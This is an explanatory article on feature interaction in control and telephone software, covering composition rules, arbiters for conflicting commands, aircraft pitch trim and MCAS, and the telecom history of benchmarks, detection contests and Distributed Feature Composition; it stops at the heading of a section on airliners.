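# Feature interaction in safety-critical control software: from telephone switches to conflicting commands in aircraft flight control

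## Features, actuators and the control of an airplane's pitch

Feature interaction is a software engineering problem in which functions that each work correctly alone change one another's behavior when they run in the same system. Telephone engineers named it in the 1980s, when services such as call forwarding began to interfere with one another. The same problem has more serious consequences in cars, aircraft and drones, because their software operates brakes, engines and control surfaces. Two functions, or a function and a human, can send commands that the machine cannot carry out together, so the system needs a rule to determine what the machine does.

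### Features and their composition

The telecommunications researcher Pamela Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, defined a feature as "an increment of functionality, usually with a coherent purpose". Cruise control is a feature of a car. A system that engineers have organized by features has the form

$$B + F_1 + F_2 + F_3 + \dots$$

where $B$ is the base system (for a car, roughly the engine, the brakes and the pedals), each $F_i$ is a feature, and the plus sign stands for composition, the operation that joins the parts into one working whole. The attraction is practical. Customers can choose the features they want, separate teams or suppliers can build them, and a manufacturer can add one years later without rewriting the rest.

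The plus sign stands for a composition operation rather than ordinary addition. Different operations produce different behavior from the same features, and with some of them even the grouping of the features changes the result. Zave says a feature interaction occurs when one or more features modify or influence another in defining the behavior of the whole system. This definition covers both accidental and deliberate interactions. Other papers use narrower definitions. *Toward User-Centric Feature Composition for the Internet of Things* (Zave, Cheung and Yarosh, 2015) defines an interaction as a conflict or inconsistency between requirements, and *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (Chu, Shedden and colleagues, 2023) limits the problem to unanticipated interactions with undesirable results. The broad definition suits control software better,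 since a planned interaction can do as much damage there as an unforeseen one.

A formal version makes the problem easier to test for. Atlee (2021), in *Feature-Oriented Requirements*, a lecture from the University of Waterloo, gives each feature $F_i$ its own requirement $\Phi_i$ and writes composition as $\oplus$. Read $\models$ as "meets" and $\wedge$ as "and". Each feature meets its requirement alone,

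$$F_1 \models \Phi_1, \quad F_2 \models \Phi_2, \quad \dots, \quad F_n \models \Phi_n,$$

yet the composed system does not meet all of them together:

$$F_1 \oplus F_2 \oplus \dots \oplus F_n \;\not\models\; \Phi_1 \wedge \Phi_2 \wedge \dots \wedge \Phi_n.$$

The base system is implicit here, since every feature runs on top of it.

An interaction can meet the condition in the second line without being a fault. Suppose cruise control is required to hold the speed that the driver has set. When the driver presses the brake and the car slows, the composed system violates that requirement, as it should. Atlee lists several interactions of this kind, including a brake override that takes precedence when a car receives commands to accelerate and brake at once. Other interactions are unplanned but harmless, as when a telephone feature that screens out a call also keeps caller identification from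 showing the number. Zave complains that most of the literature treats every interaction as bad, and adds that the boundary between good and bad is often subjective. The formula can also miss problems. If no requirement covers passenger comfort, a car can repeatedly surge and brake while meeting every $\Phi_i$.

An engineer could handle wanted interactions by writing exceptions into the features, so that cruise control's code would include "unless the driver is braking". This works for two or three features. With ten, a single feature might need an exception for each of up to 511 combinations of the other nine, and each new feature roughly doubles that number. Atlee points out that features were supposed to spare engineers this work. The alternative is to put the decision into the composition operation. In Zave's example, several telephone features handle a busy line, each with a priority,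 and the composition operation applies only the highest-priority feature whose condition holds. A lower-priority feature doesn't have to change, and the engineer who wrote it doesn't need to know that the higher-priority one exists.

### Two commands, one actuator

Features in control software are part of a loop. Sensors measure something physical, such as a car's speed, and the software compares the measurement with a goal and computes a command. The command goes to an actuator, a device that turns it into physical action, such as a motor that opens a throttle or a pump that presses a brake. The car's speed changes, the sensors measure it again, and the cycle repeats, typically many times a second.

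Several features may compute commands for the same actuator in the same cycle. Zave and colleagues describe a home automation system in which each actuator has a coordinator that receives the settings from all the features and passes one on. Such a component is an arbiter. It applies a resolution rule, which turns conflicting commands into the one command that the machine carries out.

Suppose a car has two features that set its speed. Cruise control holds 100 km/h, and its requirement $\Phi_1$ is that the speed stay within 2 km/h of that figure. A gap keeper matches the speed of any slower vehicle ahead, and its requirement $\Phi_2$ is that the gap never fall below 50 meters. Each sends a target speed to the unit that drives the throttle, which can follow only one target. Each feature meets its own requirement when it runs alone, though $\Phi_1$ does not rule out hitting a slower vehicle.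 When the car comes up 50 meters behind a truck doing 80 km/h, cruise control commands 100 km/h and the gap keeper commands 80 km/h, and no speed satisfies both requirements for more than an instant.

The engineer has to choose a rule, and the choice has physical results:

- If the throttle unit follows whichever command arrived last, the timing of messages inside the car determines its speed, and the target may flip between 80 and 100 several times a second.
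- If the unit averages the two commands, the car travels at 90 km/h, closes on the truck at 10 km/h and hits it after 18 seconds. The average satisfies neither requirement.
- Under a priority rule, where the highest-ranked source wins and the others are ignored, putting the gap keeper first keeps the car off the truck. But the gap keeper must then withdraw its command when the road clears, or cruise control will never get its turn.
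- If the unit takes the lower of the two speeds, the car stays behind the truck and returns to 100 km/h once the truck turns off. This needs no ranking at all, though it depends on the lower speed being the safer one.

A designer who leaves the rule out tends to get the first item in the list by default.

Commands can conflict even when they go to different actuators. A car's throttle and brakes are separate devices, but both change its speed, so commands to open the throttle and apply the brakes at the same time conflict just as two different throttle settings do. The term "conflicting commands" therefore covers commands to one actuator, or to one physical quantity, that cannot all be carried out. An arbiter attached to each actuator would miss the second kind of conflict, because the throttle's arbiter and the brakes' arbiter would each receive only one command.

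Besides ranking the sources, a designer can limit each source's authority, which is how far, how fast and how often it may move an actuator. The limit on how often is easy to overlook. A feature that may turn a surface by one degree has little authority if it may do so only once, but if it may do so every ten seconds, it can turn the surface by six degrees in a minute unless something else stops it. Repeated commands add up like this when each one moves the surface a further degree. Zave and colleagues deal only with settings, where each new value replaces the old one, so sending "80 km/h" twice has the same effect as sending it once.

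### Elevator, stabilizer and trim

An airplane's pitch is the up-and-down rotation of its nose. Pilots usually control it with the elevator, a hinged surface at the back of the tail. According to *Flight Controls*, a chapter of a pilot handbook from the US aviation regulator (FAA), pulling the control column back raises the rear edge of the elevator. The air then pushes the tail down harder, and the nose rises. Pushing the column forward does the reverse.

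The elevator is attached to the back of a larger surface, the horizontal stabilizer. An airliner's weight acts ahead of the wings' lift, so the nose tends to drop, and the tail normally has to push downward to keep the nose up. The force needed depends on speed, loading and the position of the wing flaps. *Aerodynamic Principles of Large-Airplane Upsets*, an article written jointly by Airbus and Boeing, explains that for any combination of these there is one elevator position at which the forces balance. That position changes with speed, and the pilot would have to keep pulling or pushing on the column to hold the elevator there.

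Trim lets the pilot stop holding force on the column. On most jet airliners the entire stabilizer can tilt. It pivots near its rear, and a motor turns a long threaded rod, called a jackscrew, to raise or lower its front edge. The pilot first sets the pitch with the elevator, then runs the trim motor until the column needs no force. By then the stabilizer is holding the pitch and the elevator is back in line with it. According to a textbook sold by the parts supplier Aircraft Spruce, the whole stabilizer moves because a permanently deflected elevator would create drag and slow the airplane.

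Trim also matters for software because a trimmed airplane disturbed by a gust or a brief pull on the column tends to return to the angle of attack for which the stabilizer is set. The elevator moves the airplane away from that angle for as long as somebody holds it, while the stabilizer sets the angle itself and stays where the motor left it.

### Angle of attack and stall

The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It differs from the pitch angle, which is the angle of the nose above the horizon. ICAO's *AUPRTA Rev 3.0* (2017), a training aid available from the United Nations' civil aviation agency, defines the angle of attack, leaving wind aside, as the pitch angle minus the flight path angle. An airplane with its nose 5 degrees up while descending along a 3-degree slope therefore has an angle of attack of 5 − (−3) = 8 degrees.

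Strunk and Knight, in *Digital Avionics*, a 2006 textbook for computer scientists, give the lift of a wing as

$$L = C_L \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\rho V^2 \cdot S,$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the air, $V$ the airplane's speed, $S$ the area of the wing, and $C_L$ a coefficient that depends on the wing's shape and its angle of attack. The coefficient rises with the angle up to a critical value. Beyond it the air no longer follows the upper surface of the wing, and lift falls off quickly. That is a stall. Pilots often associate stalls with low speed, and a slow airplane does need a larger angle to stay up, but a wing can approach its stalling angle at any speed and with the nose pointing anywhere.

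To recover from a stall, the pilot lowers the nose, which reduces the angle of attack. It is therefore reasonable to build a feature that pushes the nose down when a sensor gives a high reading for that angle, and MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX was one such feature. The crew usually cannot read the angle directly because most airliners have no cockpit indicator for it. Pilots learn that a stall is near when the airframe shakes or a device vibrates the control column.

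### Who moves the surfaces

On early airplanes, cables and rods ran from the pilot's controls to the surfaces. Larger and faster airplanes needed more force than a pilot could supply, so designers added hydraulic power. The autopilot, which holds an altitude or follows a course, added a second source of commands. A basic autopilot consists of instruments that measure the airplane's attitude and heading, and small motors that move the same controls as the pilot does. According to the FAA's handbook, a pilot can override an autopilot by hand, and the system includes a means of disconnecting it. When the pilot and a motor pull against each other on one linkage, the only rule for resolving the conflict may be that the motor gives way at a certain force.

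Fly-by-wire replaces the linkage with computers and electrical signals. Sensors measure how far the pilot has moved the column or stick, a flight computer uses that measurement as one input in calculating what each surface should do, and actuators move the surfaces. Strunk and Knight describe two ways designers use this system to keep an airplane within safe limits. With hard limits, the computer does not carry out a command that would take the airplane beyond them. With soft limits, the pilot gets warnings and a stiffer control but can still go further. Both designs require someone to write a rule into the software for resolving conflicts between the pilot and the computer.

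### How a mis-set stabilizer overpowers the elevator

The elevator and the stabilizer have separate actuators, but both control the airplane's pitch. If one is set nose-up and the other nose-down, they cancel each other, as the article from Airbus and Boeing describes. This leaves less pitch control for anything else, such as correcting the change in pitch when thrust changes.

A simplified equation shows where the limit lies. Start from an airplane in balance. Let $i$ be the angle by which the stabilizer then departs from its correct setting, and $\delta$ the deflection of the elevator, both counted as positive when they raise the nose. At an unchanged speed and angle of attack, the turning effect on the airplane is approximately

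$$M = q\,(a\,i + b\,\delta),$$

where $q = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho V^2$ is the pressure of the oncoming air, and $a$ and $b$ measure how strongly one degree of each surface acts. To keep the nose still the pilot needs $M = 0$, and therefore $\delta = -(a/b)\,i$. But the elevator can move only as far as some maximum $\delta_{\max}$. Once $i$ exceeds $(b/a)\,\delta_{\max}$ in either direction, no position of the column will hold the nose.

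The whole stabilizer tilts, while the elevator is only its hinged rear part, so $a$ is larger than $b$. If, for illustration, one degree of stabilizer has the same effect as 2.5 degrees of elevator, and the elevator can move 15 degrees, then countering six degrees of stabilizer error takes all of the elevator's movement. The pilot has trouble well before that, because the column is heavy to hold and little elevator movement is left for maneuvering.

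The pressure $q$ multiplies both terms, so flying faster strengthens both surfaces in the same proportion and gives the elevator no advantage. At very high speed the elevator may even become relatively weaker, since Airbus and Boeing warn that extreme air loads on it can reduce the pilot's ability to raise the nose.

When the FAA reviewed the original 737 MAX, it found that each MCAS command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount regardless of its current position, and that several commands in a row could move it too far for the crew to counter with the elevator alone. To recover, the crew has to move the stabilizer back. Airbus and Boeing advise that pilots in a steep, very fast dive may need nose-up trim as well as nose-up elevator, so they must still be able to command the trim.

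## Telephone networks, 1960s to 2003: how the problem was found, named and managed

According to Turner and Magill's *Special issue on feature interaction in communications and software systems* (2013), engineers first identified feature interaction in telephony. Telephone features determine who talks to whom, and a wrong outcome usually means only a lost call. But telephone companies sold dozens of features on top of one simple service, so they had to work out early how to find and settle conflicts between features.

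### Switches that ran programs

A telephone switch connects a caller's line to the line of the person called. In the older electromechanical switches, circuits fixed which physical line each telephone number reached, so adding new behavior generally required new equipment. Engineers began using computers to control switches in the early 1960s. The first public computer-controlled switch was the 1ESS, a Bell Labs design of 1965, according to Reiff-Marganiec's doctoral thesis, *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions in Evolving Telecommunications Systems* (University of Glasgow, 2002).

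A program in such a switch scans every line at regular intervals for signals such as a lifted handset, and queues each signal for the programs that process calls. The switch also keeps a record of the features each subscriber pays for and their current settings, such as the number that calls should be forwarded to. Adding call forwarding took some new code and a new entry in that record. The telephones hardly changed, so all the new features had to share the same twelve buttons and hook switch.

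At first designers dealt with conflicts by hand, which was feasible while a switch had few features and one company wrote most of them. *Service Interaction Strategies for the Intelligent Network* (1989), a Bell Labs paper, describes the procedure, in which designers went through the existing features one at a time and worked out how the new one should behave with each. Its example is automatic callback, which connects a caller to a busy line once the line is free. If the busy person has call waiting, the caller can use automatic callback only when another call is already waiting. Otherwise, call waiting accepts the new call and the caller gets no busy signal to respond to.

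*About Feature Interaction*, a page on Zave's website, dates recognition of the problem to the early 1980s. In July 1989, Bowen, Dworack, Chow and colleagues presented *The Feature Interaction Problem in Telecommunications Systems* at a software engineering conference in London. Their group worked at Bellcore, the research company that the regional telephone companies shared after the breakup of AT&T. Reiff-Marganiec credits them with introducing the problem under that name. Each feature was correct on its own, so testing the features individually more thoroughly would not have helped.

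By then the manual procedure no longer worked well. Switches had hundreds of proprietary features. Deregulation let competing suppliers put features on one network, and suppliers kept their code and documentation to themselves, so an operator might first encounter a competitor's feature when it was already running. In 1992 researchers started a series of international workshops on feature interaction. In the first volume, Velthuijsen and colleagues described the problem as a major obstacle to the rapid development of new telephone services.

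### Three calls that go wrong

The standard example is a conflict between call waiting and call forwarding on busy. Suppose Alice has both features and is talking to Bob when Carol calls her. The switch finds Alice's line in use, which triggers both features. Call waiting would let Carol hear ringing and play Alice a short tone, and Alice could then briefly press the hook to switch to Carol. Call forwarding on busy would send Carol's call to a number Alice has stored, such as her office. Carol can't wait for Alice and talk to the office at the same time, so "only one can get control", as Bredereke puts it in *Feature Orientation Considered Harmful?*, a talk from the University of Bremen.

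Both designers had specified what should happen on a busy line, and neither had allowed for another feature that handled the same situation differently. Which behavior is right depends on the subscriber's circumstances. Alice may prefer forwarding if she has an assistant at the office to take the call, but she wants the call-waiting tone if she is expecting a call from her child's school. She could also have both in sequence, with call waiting for the first extra caller and forwarding for anyone who calls after that, but somebody has to think of that arrangement and program it into the switch.

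Call screening fails in a less obvious way, because the two features need not belong to the same person. Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002), in *Feature Interaction*, a survey of the field, describe a case that runs as follows:

1. Alice has originating call screening, which blocks outgoing calls to the numbers on a list. Carol's number is on it.
2. Bob has set his telephone to forward calls to Carol when his line is busy.
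3. Alice dials Bob while he is on the phone. The screening feature looks for Bob's number on the list, doesn't find it and lets the call proceed.
4. The forwarding feature finds Bob's line busy and places a new call to Carol.
5. Carol answers, and Alice is talking to somebody on her forbidden list.

Au and Atlee (1997), in *Evaluation of a State-Based Model of Feature Interactions*, point out that Alice doesn't need Bob's help, because she can forward her own telephone to the forbidden number and then call herself.

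The designer of the screening feature relied on an assumption that had been true of every call before forwarding existed, namely that the number dialed is the number reached. In a simplified form of Au and Atlee's notation, screening relies on

$$\text{connected}(A, x) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{screened}(A, x)$$

for every party $x$. After step 5, $\text{connected}(\text{Alice}, \text{Carol})$ is true and $\text{screened}(\text{Alice}, \text{Carol})$ is false, because the feature only ever checked Bob.

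Whether the network should stop the call depends on why Alice's parents made the list. Zave describes forwarding designs that treat Bob as responsible for the second leg of the call. If the parents wanted to keep expensive numbers off their bill, and Bob pays for that leg, the call does them no harm. But the call defeats the list's purpose if they wanted to keep Alice from talking to Carol. Bob, who is also a subscriber, wants his callers to get through.

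The same thing happens at the receiving end. Carol blocks calls from Alice, but Bob's forwarding feature replaces Alice's number with Bob's as the source of the call, so the call isn't blocked. Bredereke remarks that the outcome depends on what "caller" means. Zave describes a case in which the same stored settings should produce different results in different situations. Alice forwards to Bob and Bob forwards to Carol. If Alice is on vacation and Bob is her secretary, a call for Alice should go on to Carol's telephone, because that is where Bob is. If Bob is on vacation and Alice is using his office, the call should not go on to Carol, because she is Bob's secretary and has nothing to do with Alice.

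In Zave's example of the forwarded sales call, Alice calls the number shared by a company's sales group. The group's feature selects Bob, who is on duty, and forwards the call to his cellphone. The phone is off, so Bob's personal voicemail answers, even though Alice is ready to buy and other sales representatives are idle. Zave says it would be much better to activate the sales-group feature again and find another representative.

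The designer of the voicemail feature had assumed that every call reaching Bob was for Bob. The designer of the group feature had apparently assumed that the feature's work was finished once it had forwarded the call, or once something answered. In a related example of Zave's, a conference server calls Alice, and her "find me" feature plays an announcement asking the caller to wait while it locates her. The server treats the announcement as a human answer, asks for a PIN, gets none and disconnects before Alice can pick up. In the sales case, too, the subscriber might want the opposite of what Zave recommends. A company where each customer has a regular representative may prefer that a customer leave Bob a message rather than talk to someone they don't know.

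Reiff-Marganiec distinguishes features that respond to the same event from features that act one after the other. When features respond to the same event, as in the call waiting case, a monitor at Alice's switch could detect that two had responded at once. In the other cases, the features act one at a time, possibly in different switches, and the call looks normal at every step.

### The causes in the Bellcore benchmark

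Researchers needed a common set of examples to compare their methods. Cameron, Griffeth and colleagues (1993), in *A feature-interaction benchmark for IN and beyond*, sorted interactions by cause, on the grounds that problems with the same cause may have the same solution. "IN" is the Intelligent Network, a standard architecture that was supposed to let many suppliers introduce features quickly. The Bellcore team's 1994 version of the benchmark, which became the usual reference, has 22 numbered examples and also sorts them by how many users and network components are involved. Bredereke lists its twelve causes, which fall into three groups:

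- Violated assumptions: about naming, the availability of data, the administrative domain (who runs which part of the network), control of the call, and the signaling protocol.
- Limited network support: telephones that can send few signals, and network components that can tell one another little about a call.
- Problems of distributed systems in general: competition for a resource, personalized instances of a feature (each subscriber's copy has its own settings), timing and race conditions, features spread over several machines, and operations that other events can interrupt halfway.

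The screening and sales cases both involve violated assumptions. Much everyday confusion arose instead because telephones had few signals, so features had to share them. A traveler who used a Bell calling card could press the # key to start another call without entering the card number again. Many voicemail systems used the same key to mark the end of a mailbox number or password. Anyone who called voicemail with a calling card could therefore end the call by accident when pressing #. According to Bredereke, Bell solved this by requiring callers to hold the # key for at least two seconds to start a new call. Griffeth (1996) found in *Making a Simple Interface Complex* that a brief press of the hook could mean four things depending on context: get a dial tone, add a party, switch to the held call, or drop the last party added. The network usually avoided the ambiguity by turning one of the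 features off.

Features also interfered with each other when they competed for limited resources. Some switches allowed only one database query per call, to guard against infinite loops. Call screening needed a query to fetch its list, and so did the feature that routed calls from a pizza chain's single number to the nearest branch. A customer with call screening therefore could not reach the chain on that number. In another benchmark example, two people try to return each other's calls at the same moment through automatic features. Each feature finds the other line busy, and if both users try again, the same thing can happen indefinitely.

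Better equipment removes some of these problems. A telephone with a screen and menus does not need to give one key four meanings, and a less restrictive switch can allow a second query. But Bredereke reports that Kolberg and Magill checked the benchmark against TINA, a proposed architecture with much richer communication between components, and found that several interactions were still possible. These included forwarding loops and the conflict between showing and hiding a caller's number. The remaining causes were violated assumptions and conflicting goals. Reiff-Marganiec also objects that some of the benchmark's examples are not interactions. For instance, a toll-free number that doesn't work from abroad is a deliberate restriction.

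### Pairs and combinations

The number of cases grows much faster than the number of features. With $n$ features, each can meet $n-1$ others, and counting every meeting once gives

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs. A subscriber may also have any selection of the features switched on. Each feature is either on or off, which makes $2^n$ combinations.

| Features | Pairs | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
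| 30 | 435 | 1,073,741,824 |

Leaving out combinations of fewer than two features hardly changes the total, which becomes 1,013 for ten features and 1,073,741,793 for thirty. At one test per second, testing every combination would take 17 minutes for ten features and 34 years for thirty. The first standard set for the Intelligent Network had 38 features, which gives 703 pairs and about 275 billion combinations.

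These figures leave out most of what can vary in a real network, including the order of events and which user has which feature. It matters, for example, whether call forwarding is on Alice's line or Bob's. Au and Atlee modelled calls as states and the transitions between them. A group of calls with three-way calling had 200 transitions, and one with call waiting had 1,000. When one user had three-way calling and another had call waiting, there were more than 5,000, largely because each feature could act at any point in the other's sequence.

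Not every pair of features interacts, and estimates of the share that do vary widely. Griffeth examined eight common features, which form 28 pairs, and found 37 specified interactions across 20 of those pairs. Reiff-Marganiec describes a study by Nakamura and colleagues in which a quick filter eliminated about half of the possible scenarios and some 42 percent of the rest, about a fifth of the total, contained interactions. The two studies counted different things, and several of Griffeth's features deal with the same busy line or incoming call. If their rates held for 30 features, roughly 90 to 310 pairs would interact. Engineers could still go through that many by hand, but a 31st feature would add 30 more pairs, and the engineers may have no access to a competitor's specification.

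### The detection contests

Researchers hoped to detect interactions automatically, and the benchmark gave an early measure of how hard that would be. Au and Atlee could describe 15 of the benchmark's 19 features in their notation. Their tool detected 11 of the 23 interactions (one of the 22 examples contains two), and they expected to raise that to 15. The notation did not represent how long anything takes, so the tool missed the interaction in which two people return each other's calls.

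In 1998 the fifth workshop held a contest in which entrants had to use automated tools to find interactions between pairs of features from their requirements (*A feature interaction benchmark for the first feature interaction detection contest*, 2000). According to *Feature interaction detection contest of the Fifth International Workshop on Feature Interactions* (2000), the organizers released ten features on February 15 and gave the contestants until July 15. They then added two features, with a deadline of August 1. Six contestants submitted entries.

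A team from Grenoble won the award for best tool, and *Feature Interaction Detection Using Testing and Model-Checking* (du Bousquet, 1999) describes its work. The team wrote a simulated network with four users. Its tool, Lutess, generated random but physically possible user actions. For example, nobody could hang up twice without lifting the handset in between. After each action, a separate program checked the network's response against the features' requirements. There were 78 configurations to test, made up of the 66 pairs among twelve features plus each feature paired with another copy of itself. The team ran about a million test cases on each configuration.

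Lutess reported 83 interactions and missed 19 that were on the contest committee's list of valid ones. Du Bousquet writes that three quarters of the 83 were valid and also that 14 were invalid. These figures don't quite agree, since 14 invalid reports would leave 69 valid, or 83 percent. On either count, the tool found nearly four fifths of the committee's list.

Most of the errors came from the requirements, not the search. One feature, Teen Line, restricts outgoing calls during homework hours. The team interpreted this to mean that the subscriber should not be charged for any call in those hours, so the tool reported an interaction when a forwarded call produced a charge. The committee did not accept that requirement, so the interaction counted as invalid. The tool also missed interactions with call waiting, where hanging up does not always end the communication. It was implicit in the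 informal descriptions of the other features that hanging up ends a call, but nobody had written this down as a requirement, so the tool could not check it.

The number of interactions found in the simulation also depended on the resolution rule. Suppose Alice has call forwarding and a feature that displays the caller's number. When a call to her is forwarded, the number still appears on her telephone, though it isn't ringing. The team first gave one feature priority over the other. When forwarding had priority, its output replaced that of the display feature, and this interaction did not appear. The team then tried a rule that merged the two outputs and marked any contradiction as undefined. This rule exposed the interaction and was better at exposing interactions in general. A priority rule can hinder the search for conflicts because it resolves some of them before anyone sees them.

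The team also tried a model checker, a program that explores every reachable state of a system, so it can prove that a fault never occurs. They ran it on twelve pairs of features. Lutess had found twelve interactions among them, and the model checker confirmed six. The other six were in four pairs for which it ran out of time or memory, even when the team left out one of the four users. The team used a 1990s workstation with 128 megabytes of memory, but the telephone network had only two features and four users.

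The Second Feature Interaction Contest took place with the sixth workshop, in Glasgow in May 2000. It had the same form as the first. Contestants had from August 1999 to the end of January 2000 to work on ten features, then two weeks for two more, call transfer and group ringing. This time the organizers encouraged contestants to look for interactions among three features, and judged the tools on how many features they could describe and how many valid interactions they found. *Results of the Second Feature Interaction Contest (Analysis)* (Kolberg, Magill and colleagues, 2000) reports several submissions.

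Calder and colleagues, three of whom had helped run the second contest and write up its results, were not very impressed with the field as a whole. Although the contests had turned up unexpected interactions, most published experiments were small and tested methods on interactions that were already known. Their pessimistic answer to whether research had solved the problem was that "we have failed thus far", but they thought the full picture was better, mainly because work on formal methods had greatly improved understanding of the problem.

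### Priorities, managers and negotiation

Cameron and Velthuijsen (1993), in *Feature interactions in telecommunications systems*, divided the available approaches into avoidance, detection and resolution, and judged them all partial solutions. Designers can rewrite the features if they find an interaction before the features go into service, but when one appears during a call, the network needs a resolution rule that works immediately.

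The simplest way to manage feature interactions is a priority rule. In Au and Atlee's model, the features at one end of a call form a stack, with the basic telephone service at the bottom and the highest-priority feature at the top. The top feature receives each incoming signal first and has the last chance to change each outgoing one. It can also refuse or alter a step that a feature below it is about to take. For example, call waiting, placed above the basic service, stops that service from returning a busy signal. The stack settles conflicts between features on one line, but it was not meant to deal with effects on another person's line. If the caller has automatic callback, that feature never receives the busy signal it needs, however the features on the other person's line are ordered.

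A more ambitious design adds a feature manager, a program that monitors a call's messages and controls which features may respond. In control software, this would be called an arbiter. Early feature managers relied on tables. Homayoon and Singh's used a table of relations between pairs of features to allow or block the second feature according to the status of the first. The table grows with the number of pairs, and someone must fill in the row for a competitor's feature without knowing how it works.

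In 1998, Marples and Magill built a manager that needs no table. It passes an event to the features and checks which respond. If more than one does, it treats this as an interaction. It then undoes what the features have done, works out the possible outcomes, and commits to one by a simple order of precedence. Reiff-Marganiec's thesis extends the last step. His manager builds a tree of the possible behaviors and prunes it by removing duplicates, keeping the behaviors that satisfy the most features, and then applying priorities. If more than one behavior remains, it picks one. Other rules exclude sequences of messages that make no sense.

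To do this, the manager must be able to intercept, delay and block every message, and to return the features to an earlier state. That is realistic for a telephone call, where the manager can discard a trial response before anyone hears a tone. A feature that has moved a brake or a stabilizer can't be returned to its earlier state in the same way, because the vehicle has already responded. Telephone software could also resolve a conflict by ending the call, an option that control software doesn't have while an airplane is in flight. Calder and colleagues note that many run-time methods did this, and they ask whether it is really so bad, since a single call is very cheap and the users would at most be annoyed.

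Negotiation was the third run-time approach. Suppose Alice has an unlisted number, and Bob pays for a feature that shows who is calling. A priority rule would satisfy only one of them. Bredereke mentions a compromise in which the network sends Bob a dummy number, 1-111-1111-1111, to keep Alice's real number private. Griffeth and Velthuijsen wanted software to find agreements automatically. In their 1994 design, programs called agents act for users or features and exchange proposals and counterproposals until they reach a goal that all can accept. The agents can negotiate directly, use a negotiator that suggests solutions from past cases, or let an arbitrator decide.

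Buhr and colleagues had the agents write their intentions in a shared data space, where other agents could change them, and the manufacturer Mitel used the technique in a product. Amer and colleagues had each agent rate the desirability of an outcome from 0 to 100, and in a conflict the system chose the action with the highest rating. This was still a priority rule, but the ranking was computed during the call and could change as the call went on. None of these rules blended the actions themselves, as later rules for numerical commands could, because an action such as sending a call to voicemail can't be partly carried out.

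Negotiation generally required a new architecture, because features in the existing network could hardly communicate with one another. The agents also needed to know in advance which goals conflicted. By 2002 Calder and colleagues could name only two run-time systems that looked like industrial implementations, and they suspected that companies had managed to handle their conflicts at design time.

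### Distributed Feature Composition

Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave published a different approach, Distributed Feature Composition (DFC), in 1998. They changed how the features fit together rather than adding a manager to oversee them, so the structure itself determines which feature acts first.

In DFC each feature is a separate program, called a box. For every call, a router links boxes into a chain that runs from the caller's telephone through the caller's features, then through the features of the person called, to that person's telephone. All signals travel along the chain. A box can pass a signal on, change it, absorb it or send one of its own. A box with nothing to do passes every signal on unchanged. The boxes need no information about their neighbors, so an engineer can add one without changing the others.

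The conflict between call waiting and forwarding shows why the order of the boxes matters. Suppose, in a simplified version, that both features act on the busy signal from Alice's telephone, and that her call waiting box is next to the telephone, with her forwarding box one place farther out. When Carol calls and the telephone returns a busy signal, the call waiting box absorbs it, plays Alice the tone and sends a ringing signal back to Carol. The forwarding box never receives the busy signal, so it stays inactive. If somebody else calls while Carol is waiting, the call waiting box cannot hold another caller, so it passes the busy signal to the forwarding box, which sends the new caller to Alice's office. If the boxes were in the opposite order, the forwarding box would catch the first busy signal, and call waiting would never act.

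A box's position in the chain therefore works as its priority, except that a box that doesn't act on a signal leaves it for the next one. The designer sets the order once and doesn't have to write exceptions into the features.

The chain doesn't solve every interaction. In the sales case, Alice's call passes through the group's box and then through Bob's voicemail box. The signal that Bob's telephone is unavailable travels back along the chain, so it reaches the voicemail box first. The two boxes can't be swapped, because the call has to pass through the group before the network knows that it is for Bob. The group's box could mark the call so that personal voicemail doesn't answer it, but the designers of both features would have to know this convention. A similar problem arises when a call is forwarded past a screening list, because the caller's screening box has let the call through before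 the forwarding box changes its destination. Zave examined such cases in a paper on address translation, which won the best-paper award at the 2003 workshop. The paper sets out principles, from the users' point of view, for what should happen when a feature replaces one address with another, and conventions for all features to follow.

AT&T implemented DFC in a project called Eclipse, which included internet telephony, so the architecture was developed further than most of its rivals. Bredereke complained that DFC supported only some of the concepts that modern services needed and that it had no layers.

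### Are interactions defects?

DFC reflects a particular view of feature interaction, which Zave defends with the busy-line features that she ranks by priority. Suppose a feature $B_1$ acts under condition $E_1$, and a new feature $B_2$ with higher priority acts under $E_2$. Without the ranking, the condition of $B_1$ would have to become

$$E_1 \wedge \neg E_2,$$

that is, "$E_1$ and not $E_2$". With the ranking, $B_1$ does nothing when both conditions hold, although its own description says that it should act. This is a feature interaction by any formal test. Zave's point is that it is also what the designers wanted, and that it would not exist without the composition rule. She regards such interactions as a by-product of modularity. Engineers who want to add features without rewriting the old ones must let the new features change what the old ones do.

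Some interactions give users something that neither feature could provide alone. Zave describes a physician who calls patients from home. An identification feature shows the patient the physician's work address and hides the home number. If the patient calls back, the call goes to the work address, where a "find me" feature locates the physician, who may have left home by then.

Much of the literature took the opposite view, that feature interactions are harmful. The Bellcore benchmark of 1994 defined them as interactions that interfere with the desired operation of a feature, which makes every feature interaction a defect by definition. This was a sensible way to limit the job for engineers looking for faults in a network. Calder and colleagues accepted that particular interactions may be benign, but thought that in general they could do severe damage. Zave also acknowledged the damage.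 In *Feature interactions and formal specifications in telecommunications* (1993) she had shown how known formal specification techniques could eliminate many interactions, and in the FAQ she calls interaction the "dark side" of features.

Bredereke accepts that some interactions are desirable. He objects instead that describing a system by features makes each feature explicit but leaves the interactions implicit in the composition operator, where they are hard to see. He would rather repair the requirements. His own specification of a telephone system separates the device, the person and the role, such as "sales representative", that a telephone number had stood for. Screening and forwarding then each come in several kinds, and a change of device no longer disrupts a list that blocks a role. When he checked the new specification, the conflict between screening and forwarding was gone, but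 he found that two screening features contradicted each other and needed another feature to resolve this.

Zave's argument about definitions is the stronger one. A detection tool that compares the combined system with each feature's own requirement will report $B_1$'s silence just as it reports a real fault, and only a person who knows what the subscribers want can tell them apart. But her example has two features and an engineer who has thought about both. With ten features, a single ranking fixes the outcome of all 1,013 combinations of two or more, and probably nobody has considered most of them. Zave herself gives an example in which a subscriber has a feature called Quiet Time, which asks callers whether their call is urgent and disconnects them if it isn't. The subscriber has also specified that calls from certain people should be forwarded, so that they get through. One of these people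 says that the call isn't urgent and is cut off, because the network applied Quiet Time when it should have applied forwarding.

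## Airliners, 1988 to 2015: pilots, autopilots and protections commanding the same surfaces

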